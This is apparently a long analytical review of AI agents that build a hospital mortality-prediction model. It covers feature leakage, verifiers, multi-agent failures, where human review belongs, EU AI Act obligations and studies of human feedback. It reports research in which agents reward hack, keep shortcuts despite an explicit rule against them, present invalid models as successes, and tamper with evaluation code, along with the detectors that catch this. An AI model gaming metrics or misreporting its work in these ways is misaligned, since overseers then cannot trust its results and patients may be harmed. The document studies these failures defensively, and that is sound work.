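A simple defence against leaks is a filter with a list of forbidden column names, such as "length of stay" and "procedures". Bao and colleagues tested one by changing only the column names. The filter caught the leak in all 10 runs with the original names, but in none with meaningless names or names that sounded like admission data. The search still picked the same leaking columns because it uses only the numbers in them.

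The verifier in *LeakBench* checks provenance, the record of where a feature came from, and it caught the leak in all ten runs under every naming scheme. It traces each feature to its source columns and looks up when those become available. A feature built from several columns is available only when all of them are:

$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_{\text{source},\,j}$$

Suppose the hospital's agents combine age and length of stay into a column named *frailty_score*. Age has the label 1 and length of stay has the label 0, so the new column gets a 0, even though its name doesn't suggest a problem. If an agent declares no sources for a column it has built, the verifier treats the column as unavailable. In an early test, the verifier used this rule to catch a Claude agent that had included a leaking variable in new count features.

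A name filter would also miss *dx_3*, because the name contains nothing to match. A provenance check would catch it only if somebody had recorded that staff assign the code at discharge. The hospital's coding staff know this, but the agents can't reliably infer it from the values.

The original column names seem to help language models avoid leaking columns. One small model chose a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names, and in all five readable runs with meaningless or misleading ones. Bao and colleagues have not tested whether the September models would still follow the admission rule if the columns had names like *dx_3*. The zeros reported for those models may therefore be too optimistic for a hospital with cryptic column names.

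Once the verifier has found a leak, a simple program can remove it without a language model. In all ten runs, deleting the flagged columns and retraining the model removed the leak, leaving an AUPRC of 0.277. Bao and colleagues conclude that a more elaborate loop, in which an agent revises its own work, was unnecessary for this task.

They also varied what the verifier told the agent, with three runs for each kind of feedback. Asking the agent to try again or telling it only that it had failed never worked. When the verifier stated the prediction-time principle without naming any column, the agent removed every leak in one round. It also discarded some valid columns, and AUPRC was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the feedback named the offending columns.

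The verifier accepts whatever sources an agent declares, so a false declaration passes. It also doesn't detect leaks that arise while the code processes the data, for example when an agent standardises blood test results using the average of all patients, including those in the test data. When the team made the verifier miss 20% of leaking features, leaks remained in 60% of runs.

### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

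The leaking columns in *LeakBench* are an ordinary part of hospital records. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) deliberately plants shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks. Each shortcut raises the score on a public test set but is useless on a hidden one, and agents are free to ignore it. In one task, the same people or devices supply records to both the training and test data, like the patient with five hospital stays. In another, test records have near copies in the training data. The third contains only noise, so an honest agent should report that it can't beat 50% accuracy.

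Across seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the task with near copies and 16.3% on the task with noise. Among the agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

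Two language models judged the runs, with access to each run's code, logs and score on the hidden data. On the two tasks that involved predicting a quantity, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for runs judged invalid and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. People labelled only 31 runs, mostly hard cases, and each judge agreed with them on 19 of the 25 with clear labels. A third judge, from a company whose models were not among the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

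In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule that gains from leakage, duplication or similar shortcuts would not count. With this rule, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, as its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four of the seven models showed no significant change.

The agents often described the shortcuts they had taken. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges considered invalid, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method. In 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a success. The rule affected these descriptions more than it affected the models. Where an agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, it openly doubted the validity of its work in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% with it, but it submitted the invalid model anyway. An analyst at the hospital could therefore find faults that the score hides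 by reading the agents' notes, but would have to recognise a fault even when the agent describes it as a useful pattern.

An agent can also interfere with how the score is calculated. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested for this on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of texts. Agents given an ordinary instruction to improve the metric tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the runs. None tried to use held-out test data during training.

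The detectors used a digital fingerprint of the evaluation code, which changes if anyone edits the code; a log of the files each run opened; and a second calculation of the metric with an untouched copy of the code. When the final score came only from the untouched copy, no tampering succeeded, but the median run took about 25–31% longer. The detectors raised no false alarms in control runs with an agent that changed nothing.

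The 50% figure is a poor guide to current systems. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, two small models that were already old. The rate was also 50% for both models, as it would be if one of the study's two agent designs always tampered and the other never did. The detection methods don't depend on the model, so they should apply to current systems better than the rate does.

In scripted attacks, protecting the evaluation did not stop access to the test data, and blocking that access did not stop tampering with the evaluation. Using both protections stopped both attacks, but they wouldn't catch *dx_3*, because the hospital's agents have permission to read that column and the evaluation code works as intended.

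### Faults that arise between agents

The omission of *dx_3* from the data agent's report is one case of a wider problem. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. They developed the types by closely reading 150 run records, and expert annotators applied them with high agreement. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

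*LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring multi-agent systems, briefly defines several kinds of misalignment between agents that could affect the hospital. An agent may withhold information that another needs, as the data agent does with *dx_3*, or ignore what another agent reports. A conversation may restart and lose its context, so that a decision about how to count transferred patients disappears halfway through the run. The agents may also drift from the task, for example by improving accuracy when the user asked for AUPRC.

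Sending more messages only partly helps. As *ToMAS* (2026) points out, agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when the messages arrive. The data agent could mention that staff fill in *dx_3* at discharge, and the prompt agent could mention that the model must predict at admission, but someone would still have to connect the two facts.

An unchecked assumption can be just as harmful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. In the hospital's pipeline, the model agent might assume that the data agent had kept each patient's stays together when splitting the data, while the data agent assumed that the model agent would do the splitting. The test score would then look normal or slightly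 better.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured how often a correct result hides earlier mistakes. They examined 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems on web research, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Of the 258 runs that succeeded, 140 (54.3%) contained at least one local error that didn't decide the outcome, such as an invented fact or a wrong action. A language model found the errors, and two people who checked a sample of 73 both accepted 64 of them.

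Agents seldom repaired each other's work. Across all the runs, they made 3,044 errors. The agent that made the error fixed or worked around 34.6% of them, a manager agent intervened in 9.8%, and another specialist agent repaired 1.4%. Another 17.6% stayed in the work, and later steps built on them. Most of the rest were trivial. These figures give little support to a hospital that expects its specialist agents to catch each other's mistakes, although none of the runs trained a mortality model, and success was easier to judge in that study because the tasks had known answers.

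Later agents can introduce errors as well as correct them. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent that passes on an earlier error, one that corrects it, and one that overrides a correct answer with a wrong one. If the data agent removes *dx_3* and the model agent restores it because the validation score dropped, the model agent has made a sound pipeline worse.

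Errors also become harder to recognise as agents rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote prose, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the sources. A language model without access to the correct answers flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost had become a wrong growth rate, and then part of a plausible sentence about the company's difficulties.

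Checks after every handover left 16.2% of the errors in the final reports, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. The comparison is biased towards the early checks, because the final check could detect errors but had no later agent to correct them. All the checks also compared the figures with known correct values, which a hospital usually lacks. The fall from 72.0% to 50.9% is better evidence for checking early, because that test didn't use those values.

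Something similar could happen with the two hospitals in the Chinese data that reported almost no deaths. Their mortality looks odd in the table of raw counts. But the data agent could merge them into an overall death rate, the model agent could train on it, and the manager could report that "the data passed quality checks". A doctor who read only that report would find nothing to question.

Some faults aren't caused by any single agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole, because components can interact badly even when each works as designed. Suppose the hospital's model correctly identifies high-risk patients, the staff give them closer care, and more of them survive. If the agents retrain the model on these patients' records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. The new model's test score would be accurate for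 the new records, but staff who trusted the model would withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive.

### A missing rule and a broken rule

If the hospital asks for the highest AUROC and doesn't mention when the model must predict, an agent that uses length of stay has followed its instructions. Bao and colleagues call this objective misspecification. If the hospital states that the model must predict at admission and the agent uses length of stay anyway, the agent has broken a rule, and they consider this closer to specification gaming. They don't attribute intent in either case. The two models may have the same features and the same misleading score, but the hospital needs a different remedy for each fault.

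A person can prevent the missing-rule fault by writing a better specification. The clearest evidence is from the September runs, where one added instruction reduced leaks by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra from ten in ten runs to none. Because the instruction stated a time instead of listing forbidden columns, it also covered columns that nobody had thought to list. It works only if the user knows that the prediction time matters and the agents can tell when each column becomes available. The coding staff could supply that information in a short description of each field.

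Specifying a rule more clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. DeepSeek V3 received the same instruction in August and leaked in nine runs out of ten. In the work of Prasad and colleagues, more than half of the runs were invalid despite the rule against shortcuts. That rule may have been harder to apply because it was more general than "predict at admission", but the agents' own doubts about their methods suggest that misunderstanding explains only some of the cases. For the other cases, the hospital needs safeguards that work whether or not the agent cooperates, such as removing forbidden columns before the run, checking provenance, or calculating the final score where the agents can't change it.

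In a pipeline with several agents, the two faults are easy to confuse. If the hospital stated the rule but the prompt agent left it out of the JSON, the model agent might use length of stay without ever having received the rule. To the hospital, this would look like disobedience. A stricter instruction to the model agent would fix this run, but the prompt agent could still drop the next constraint. To find the cause, an analyst has to compare the hospital's original request with the exact instructions the model agent received.

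## Where should a person be asked to decide?

An analyst who compares the hospital's request with the model agent's instructions after a run can explain how a constraint went missing, but a doctor who compared them before training could have prevented the fault. Pausing for more reviews like this would catch more faults early, but each review takes someone's time and keeps the agents waiting. Where to place a review depends on what information the reviewer has that the agents lack, how serious the consequences would be if the mistake were found later, and whether anyone could undo the step.

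### Possible oversight points

Only the hospital knows what it wants the prediction for, and the admissions table doesn't record that aim, so the user specification is an obvious place to stop and ask. If the aim is to save lives through closer care, the model should perhaps leave out people admitted for end-of-life care, whose deaths closer care wouldn't prevent. Changing the specification takes almost no work before the run, but after deployment it can require new features, a new model and a new test. Khuat and colleagues expected in 2022 that formulating the problem and understanding its context would be the last phase of machine learning to need people.

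The plan is as easy to change as the specification, because it is only text. A data scientist may know that the hospital replaced its laboratory system three years ago, so that ten years of blood tests would mix two sets of units, or that the ward's computers can't run a large neural network. If nobody mentions this, the agents may waste a day of computing on a model that the hospital can't use, though this wouldn't harm a patient.

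Mistakes in the data and the permitted features are harder to notice and take more work to fix. The coding staff know when *dx_3* gets its value, and an analyst may know why one site reports almost no deaths. The step is reversible if the agents work on a copy of the records, because they can rebuild the table at any time, but every later step depends on that table. If the hospital discovers the discharge code after the final test, it has to retrain the model, find new test patients and tell the ward that the model is much weaker than promised.

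An analyst may know that two sites number their patients separately, so a patient seen at both has two identifiers and could end up in both the training and the test data. The split between training and test data is easy to redraw before training, but afterwards the agents also have to retrain every model that learned from the wrong patients.

Choosing the metric means deciding which errors matter most, which can't be worked out from the records. Khuat and colleagues point out that people may put up with disliking 40% of the music a program recommends, whereas a 20% false-positive rate in recommended convictions would be appalling. A ward with four monitored beds needs the four top-ranked patients to be the right ones, while a ward that only asks nurses to look in more often can accept many more false alarms. If the metric changes later, rescoring saved models takes minutes, but the agents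 will already have tuned those models towards the old metric.

Once the agents have used the final test's result to revise the model, the hospital has to wait for new patients before it can test the model again. With 20,000 admissions a year and a mortality of 2%, six months of new data would include about 200 deaths. It therefore makes sense for the agents to stop just before the test, when a person can still correct the features and the split and write down what result would be good enough. Someone who sets that standard after seeing an AUPRC of 0.29 may be tempted to choose one the model already meets, such as 0.28.

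At deployment, mistakes begin to affect patients. Staff know whether the night shift can respond to an alert and which fields are empty when a patient arrives. The hospital can switch off a bad model in a minute, but it can't make up for care that patients have already missed. It can reduce this risk by first running the model for a few weeks and storing the predictions without showing them to staff. *dx_3* would be empty for every new arrival, so someone would probably notice the fault before anyone relied on the model.

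Changing the model after deployment carries the same risk, and this may happen every month if agents retrain it automatically. The ward's staff may know that a new treatment or coding manual has made last year's records misleading. If the hospital has kept the previous version, it can restore that version quickly, but it can't reverse decisions that staff have already based on the new one. A working model is normally still in place while someone reviews its replacement, so waiting a few days usually does little harm.

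Different people should be asked at these points. Khuat and colleagues note that the interests of people involved in a project usually don't correspond to single stages of the work, and that some people need fine control while others only need a way to supply information. A member of the coding staff can answer the question about *dx_3* in a minute and has no reason to read the plan. A system that sends every question to whoever typed the request will often ask someone who doesn't know the answer.

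*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) describes workflows in which an agent saves the result of each stage as a readable file, which a person can edit before the next stage begins. The evidence is informal, but 30 of 33 users reported editing a lot at the first stage, little in the middle and a lot at the end. They set the direction at the first stage, and at the last they traced where the result had departed from earlier decisions. A slide-making workflow shows the user an outline before the agent drafts any slides, because a wrong outline spoils everything that follows and is easiest to correct at that point.

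Van Clief and McDermott collected these reports in conversations within an invite-only community, and most of the work was content production, such as animated videos. People edited the middle stages lightly, but those stages may have needed more correction than they got. Anyone can see at the end that a script is too long, but a mortality model that relies on *dx_3* looks excellent at the end. The features and the split come in the middle of the hospital's pipeline, so a doctor who also reviewed the middle lightly would skim the steps where hidden faults are most likely to arise.

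### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a run contains a fault, and *L* the loss that the hospital avoids by finding the fault at the stop instead of later. Without the stop, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the hospital pays the cost of review, *c*, on every run. The reviewer finds a share *d* of the faults, which saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. The reviewer also objects to some sound runs, at a false-alarm rate *a*, and each false alarm causes needless rework, *w*. A stop is worth its cost when the saving exceeds both expenses:

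$$p \times d \times L > c + (1 - p) \times a \times w$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in five has a serious fault in its features (*p* = 0.2) and that finding it at the stop saves 40 hours of work. A review takes one hour, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 and each false alarm wastes two hours. If the reviewer finds half of the faults, the stop saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 hours per run. Reviewing and false alarms take 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.16 hours, so the stop saves a net 2.84 hours. If the reviewer finds only one fault in ten, the saving falls to 0.8 hours and the stop loses a net 0.36 hours.

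The stop breaks even when the doctor finds 14.5% of the faults (*d* = 0.145). A doctor who reads only "missing values filled, 212 features ready" will probably find fewer. She might find far more with a list showing each column's source and when staff fill it in, so the hospital can make a wasteful stop useful by changing what she sees, without moving the stop. Her detection rate can fall if she has to review many similar requests.

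*L* depends on how the fault would otherwise be found. If the plan names a software library that doesn't exist, the code will crash and an agent will fix it, perhaps in half an hour. Even a reviewer who found every such fault would save only 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 hours per run, far less than the hour she spent reviewing. The rule therefore favours stops for faults that produce no error message.

Each extra stop is worth less than the one before, because fewer faults remain for the reviewer to find. The table continues the example with three stops in a row. It assumes that each reviewer finds half the remaining faults, that finding a fault at any stop saves the same 40 hours, and that the reviewers' misses are independent.

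| Stop | Chance that a fault remains | Hours saved | Hours spent | Net gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.16 | 2.84 |
| Second | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.19 | −0.19 |

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all three reviewers read the same summary from the manager agent, and the summary leaves out *dx_3*, all three will miss it. In the extreme case, the later reviewers miss exactly the faults the first one missed, and the second stop saves nothing and loses 1.18 hours. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the raw records of ten patients, is more useful than having another person read the same page.

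The rule also counts only the losses included in *L*. In the example, those are hours of staff time, but patients bear much of the harm from a bad mortality model. When *d* is 0.1, the stop looks wasteful, yet it keeps a faulty model off the ward in 2% of runs. The hospital could include patient harm in *L*, but it would then need to express a preventable death in hours of work. Few hospitals would want to, and any figure they chose would dominate the result. It seems more sensible to require a person to decide before any step that can affect patients and can't be fully undone, and to use the rule for the other steps.

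The formula omits some effects of a stop. A reviewer can make a sound pipeline worse by removing a valid column, and the harm goes beyond the rework. The agents may stand idle overnight while they wait for a doctor, and *c* should include that delay. A stop can also change *p*. In the August runs by Bao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 leaked somewhat less often when the instructions warned of an audit. People may do the opposite and write a less careful specification if they expect someone else to check it later.

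At first, the hospital can only guess *p* and *d*, but the formula still shows which guess matters. With the other numbers as above, a reviewer who finds half of the faults is worth her time if more than about 6% of runs are faulty. If she finds only a tenth, that threshold rises to about 29%.

### Stopping every run or only suspicious ones

A fixed stop pauses every run for a person's decision. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes one on n8n, an open-source platform where users connect language models to other software in a visual editor. Someone submits content through a form, a language model improves it, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer by email or by Slack, a workplace chat service. The workflow publishes the content if the reviewer approves it and starts a separate procedure if the reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer doesn't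 respond in time, the request goes to a manager.

The hospital needs a similar rule for when the doctor does not answer. If the agents treat her silence as approval, she is only on the loop, whatever the pipeline diagram shows. If they wait indefinitely, the staff will soon look for a way to bypass her. The agents can avoid both problems by passing the question to a named colleague who also knows what the columns mean.

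A triggered stop pauses a run only when something about it looks risky or uncertain. Tang and colleagues describe a workflow that handles invoices. Software reads the text of an uploaded invoice, a Claude model extracts fields such as the supplier and the amount due, and ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with an existing database. Clear cases go through automatically, but in ambiguous cases the workflow waits for a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

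Triggers save reviewing time if they pick out the right runs. Suppose that the hospital makes 100 runs with the numbers used above, 20 of them faulty, and that the reviewer finds half of the faults in the runs she reviews. Reviewing every run takes 100 hours and gains 284 hours after subtracting review time and needless rework. Now suppose that a trigger selects 25 runs, including 15 of the faulty ones. The reviewer finds half of those faults, which saves 300 hours. Subtracting 25 hours of reviewing and two hours of needless rework leaves a net gain of 273 hours. The hospital gets nearly the same benefit with a quarter of the reviewing. If the trigger did no better than chance, the 25 reviews would gain only 71 hours.

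The choice of trigger therefore matters. The invoice workflow mainly checks for output that is malformed, inconsistent, duplicated or ambiguous. Tang and colleagues note that it doesn't fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice. If the model misreads 1,500 as 7,500 on a new invoice and the result is correctly formatted, the workflow may not flag it as ambiguous.

An agent's own uncertainty would be a weak trigger for the hospital, because an agent that finds *dx_3* highly predictive has no reason to be uncertain about it. Conditions that an ordinary program can check are more promising. For example, the pipeline could stop when a column has no recorded source, when one site's death rate is far below the others, when the data agent drops more than 1% of the patients, or when a single column raises AUPRC sharply. The last trigger would send unusually good results to a person,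 although most designers would think first of checking bad ones. It would also stop the pipeline for some legitimate discoveries.

Triggers suit frequent steps that the hospital can reverse. A fixed stop is better at deployment, which happens rarely and affects patients, because triggers miss the faults that nobody expected.

### How often designers build in a human decision

Tang and colleagues also collected 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. They followed the connections from each model for up to six steps to see whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending an email or updating a database. They found a human decision before such an action in only 167 workflows, or 2.78%.

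| What stands between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Automatic logic, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing that the researchers detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No language-model step that the analysis could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

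Many workflows have no action to approve, so the share among those that can act, 167 of 4,268 (3.9%), is more informative. Even this may overstate how well people control the actions, because a workflow needed only one path with a human decision to be counted in the first row, and its other paths could lead straight to an external action.

However, the method may have missed some human control. The researchers counted a step only if it had a clear marker, such as an approval component or the words "wait for approval". A workflow that saves a reply as a draft also leaves the decision to a person, who has to press "send", but it contains no approval step. The team checked its classification by hand on 200 workflows, but a representative sample of that size would contain only five or six with a human decision, too few to show how reliably the method finds them.

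The workflows are public templates, and many are probably examples or tutorials. The files show how someone designed a workflow but not how anyone runs it, and a company that downloads a template may add an approval step before using it. Most of the workflows also do work unlike a hospital's. The most common main task was generating text, at 31%, and some of that text may matter too little to justify stopping for an employee to check it. The low figure suggests that a hospital can't expect a ready-made workflow to contain the stops it needs, but it doesn't prove that designers neglect oversight where it is needed.

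### Limits set before the run

A person can also decide in advance what the agents may change. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Before a run, a researcher sets the task, the metric, a simple baseline to beat and the one block of the pipeline that the agents may edit. The researcher also writes a software contract, which states what the new code may use and what form its inputs and outputs must have. The agents then work in rounds, and nobody has to approve the individual changes. An Analyst agent proposes a change, a Coder agent writes it, and an isolated environment inserts it into the fixed pipeline and tests it. A Recorder agent logs the result for the next round.

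One of the team's tasks was to recognise handwritten digits. The agents could rewrite only the decoder, the last step, which turns the network's output signals into a digit. The trained network and the way it received images stayed fixed, and the agents had no access to the test images. Each run continued until the system had evaluated 250 working decoders. The best result raised accuracy from 79.88% to 92.83%. If a person had spent ten minutes approving each candidate, a single run would have required more than 40 hours of review.

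Software enforced only some of the limits on the agents. The environment accepted code only for the chosen block, so the agents couldn't rewrite the rest of the pipeline through their proposals. When the team compared the system with other search methods on the digits, it restricted all of them to a catalogue of permitted decoders. Software enforced the catalogue for the other methods, but the agents received it only as text in a prompt, which they could have ignored. Moloshnikov and colleagues inspected the logs of all the agent runs and found no decoder from outside the catalogue.

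That result is encouraging, but it may not hold for a rule that keeps an agent from getting a better score. In the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, agents often broke one such rule, which banned shortcuts. The hospital should therefore delete forbidden columns from the agents' copy of the data instead of relying on the prompt.

Preparation can also give the agents knowledge they lack. For the digits, the researchers wrote a more detailed prompt that listed 12 classes of method, guided the Analyst through a review of past failures and showed which classes it had already explored. With the language model Perplexity Sonar as Analyst, the simple prompt never improved on the baseline in ten runs, while the detailed one passed 90% accuracy in all ten. A person's work before the run can therefore make a large difference, at least with a weaker model.

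For its mortality model, the hospital could fix the patients, the permitted columns, the split and the metric, and let the agents change only the type of model and its settings. The agents could then work all night without asking anyone, but they couldn't invent a useful new feature, such as the time since a patient's last blood test, unless someone widened the limits. Any mistake in the fixed part would also affect every candidate. If *dx_3* is on the list of permitted columns, all 250 models can use it, and the search will probably select those that do. The hospital still has to review the features carefully, but one review can cover the whole search.

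### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't prescribe stops during development. The European Commission's text, as amended in July 2026, requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The system's developer (the "provider") can build these measures in or identify measures for the organisation using the system (the "deployer") to carry out. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

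Article 14 bars deployers from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which can recognise people from their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The article does not require double confirmation for the hospital's model.

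The Act's introductory recitals explain its articles but don't create duties. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The recital is about oversight of the finished system, but deleting forbidden columns before the run follows the same idea more closely than telling the agents in a prompt not to use them.

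The European Commission's *Article 10* comes closer to the decisions that agents make during development. It requires suitable governance of the data used for training, validation and testing. This covers design choices, the origin of the data, preparation such as cleaning and labelling, and assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Treating *dx_3* as a diagnosis known on arrival is one such assumption. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must reflect the setting where the system will operate.

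The 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 10 but not this list. The article doesn't require a named person to approve the features before training, so pausing for that approval is only one way for the hospital to meet the duty. If agents make the choices, the hospital will still need to be able to explain them.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. These purposes mostly concern a system in operation, so the article doesn't clearly require a record of which agent decided to keep *dx_3*. A hospital that wants that record should ask for it when it sets up the pipeline.

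*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that adds the Act's definitions, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Monthly retraining that the assessment already covers would not qualify, but using the mortality model to decide who leaves intensive care probably would, because that is a new purpose. Agents that update the model can't be expected to tell reliably which changes qualify, which is another reason to have a person decide on changes after deployment.

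The hospital may have the duties of both provider and deployer. By the same site's definitions, an organisation is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A hospital that asks agents to build a mortality model and then runs it on its own wards seems to be a provider as well as the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who isn't allowed to disregard the model's predictions would lack the necessary authority.

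All of this depends on whether the model counts as high-risk. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, a triage tool that is also a medical device has to follow both the high-risk rules for medical devices and those for the uses listed in Annex III. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the draft as saying that emergency triage systems "may qualify as medical devices" if they meet the legal definition. A model that ranks newly admitted patients for closer care resembles triage, but it may not be emergency triage. The hospital would need legal advice on that and on whether the model is a medical device.

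The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. If the hospital's model falls into both groups, the Annex III duties will presumably apply from 2 December 2027.

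## Does human feedback during the run improve the result?

Pausing the pipeline for human review is useful only if the reviewer's comments lead to a better model. Most experiments on this question use agents that do machine-learning research. These agents choose data, write code and test models as the hospital's agents do, but they produce a written paper, so the results depend on who grades the papers and how.

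### Feedback after every stage

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that takes a research idea from a person and returns code and a report. A "PhD" agent collects earlier papers and plans the experiment with a "Postdoc" agent. Two engineer agents prepare the data, and a separate module writes the experiment's code and revises it repeatedly. The PhD agent then writes the report with a "Professor" agent. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after every subtask, and the person lets it continue or sends the agents back with notes, for example to add a technique they left out.

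The team first ran the system alone on five questions, such as whether the order of words affects language models' answers to multiple-choice tests. Three models each wrote a paper on every question. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each, using the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their average score was 3.8 out of 10. Researchers then guided the system through two papers each, one on a topic of their own and one on a topic from the list. Outside reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.38. Papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024 averaged about 5.9.

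The models were GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between autonomous and guided runs is more interesting, but the published comparison averages all three models for the autonomous runs, while the guided runs used o1-mini for everything except the literature review. The table therefore also includes the scores for o1-mini working alone.

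| Criterion | Alone, three models | Alone, o1-mini | Guided, mostly o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.13 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.38 |

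With o1-mini as the baseline, the overall gain stays at 0.58, but the gain in quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Scores for contribution and significance barely change with either baseline. Reviewers seem to have found the guided papers better executed and written, but no more important.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Half of the guided papers were on topics the researchers chose themselves, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because the guided papers on listed topics scored even higher, at 4.5. The researchers may, however, have picked the easier topics from the list. A more serious problem is that guided runs could repeat a weak stage, and the second attempt might have been better even if the person had written only "try again". The study had no group of runs that received only that instruction.

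The sample was also small. For each kind of topic, the average rating with human guidance is a multiple of 0.25, as it would be if it came from four ratings. If there were eight ratings in total, the gain is fewer than five points summed across all of them.

The researchers who guided the agents were less impressed, rating the quality of their experiments at 2.38 out of 5, whereas the students had rated o1-mini's unguided experiments at 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. A person with a clear plan also judges by a stricter standard than a stranger does, so these ratings don't show that guidance made the experiments worse.

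### Automated reviewers and human reviewers

The team also had a language model review the autonomous papers. It gave them an average of 6.1 out of 10, slightly above the level of an accepted NeurIPS paper, while people gave them an average of 3.8. The reviewing model also ranked the three models in the opposite order from people, who gave o1-preview 4.0, o1-mini 3.8 and GPT-4o 3.5, while the automated scores were 5.9, 6.0 and 6.2, respectively.

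An automated reviewer of this kind had earlier been 65% accurate at predicting which of 500 conference submissions would be accepted, compared with 66% for people. Those submissions were written by people, whereas in *Agent Laboratory* the agents revise each report with the help of automated review scores, so they keep changes that raise the score whether or not a human reader would notice an improvement. The hospital's agents keep *dx_3* for a similar reason. Researchers who rely on automated grading to study human feedback could therefore mistake a higher score for a better result.

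### How often and at which stage

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, varied when and how often a human intervened. Their system has 23 stages, from defining a topic to checking the finished paper's citations. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. They report acceptance as a share of usable papers. The last column below gives accepted papers out of all ten topics, so that failing to finish the hard topics doesn't raise a mode's acceptance rate.

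| Mode | Stages with guidance | Usable papers | Mean score of usable papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 early and late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
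| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

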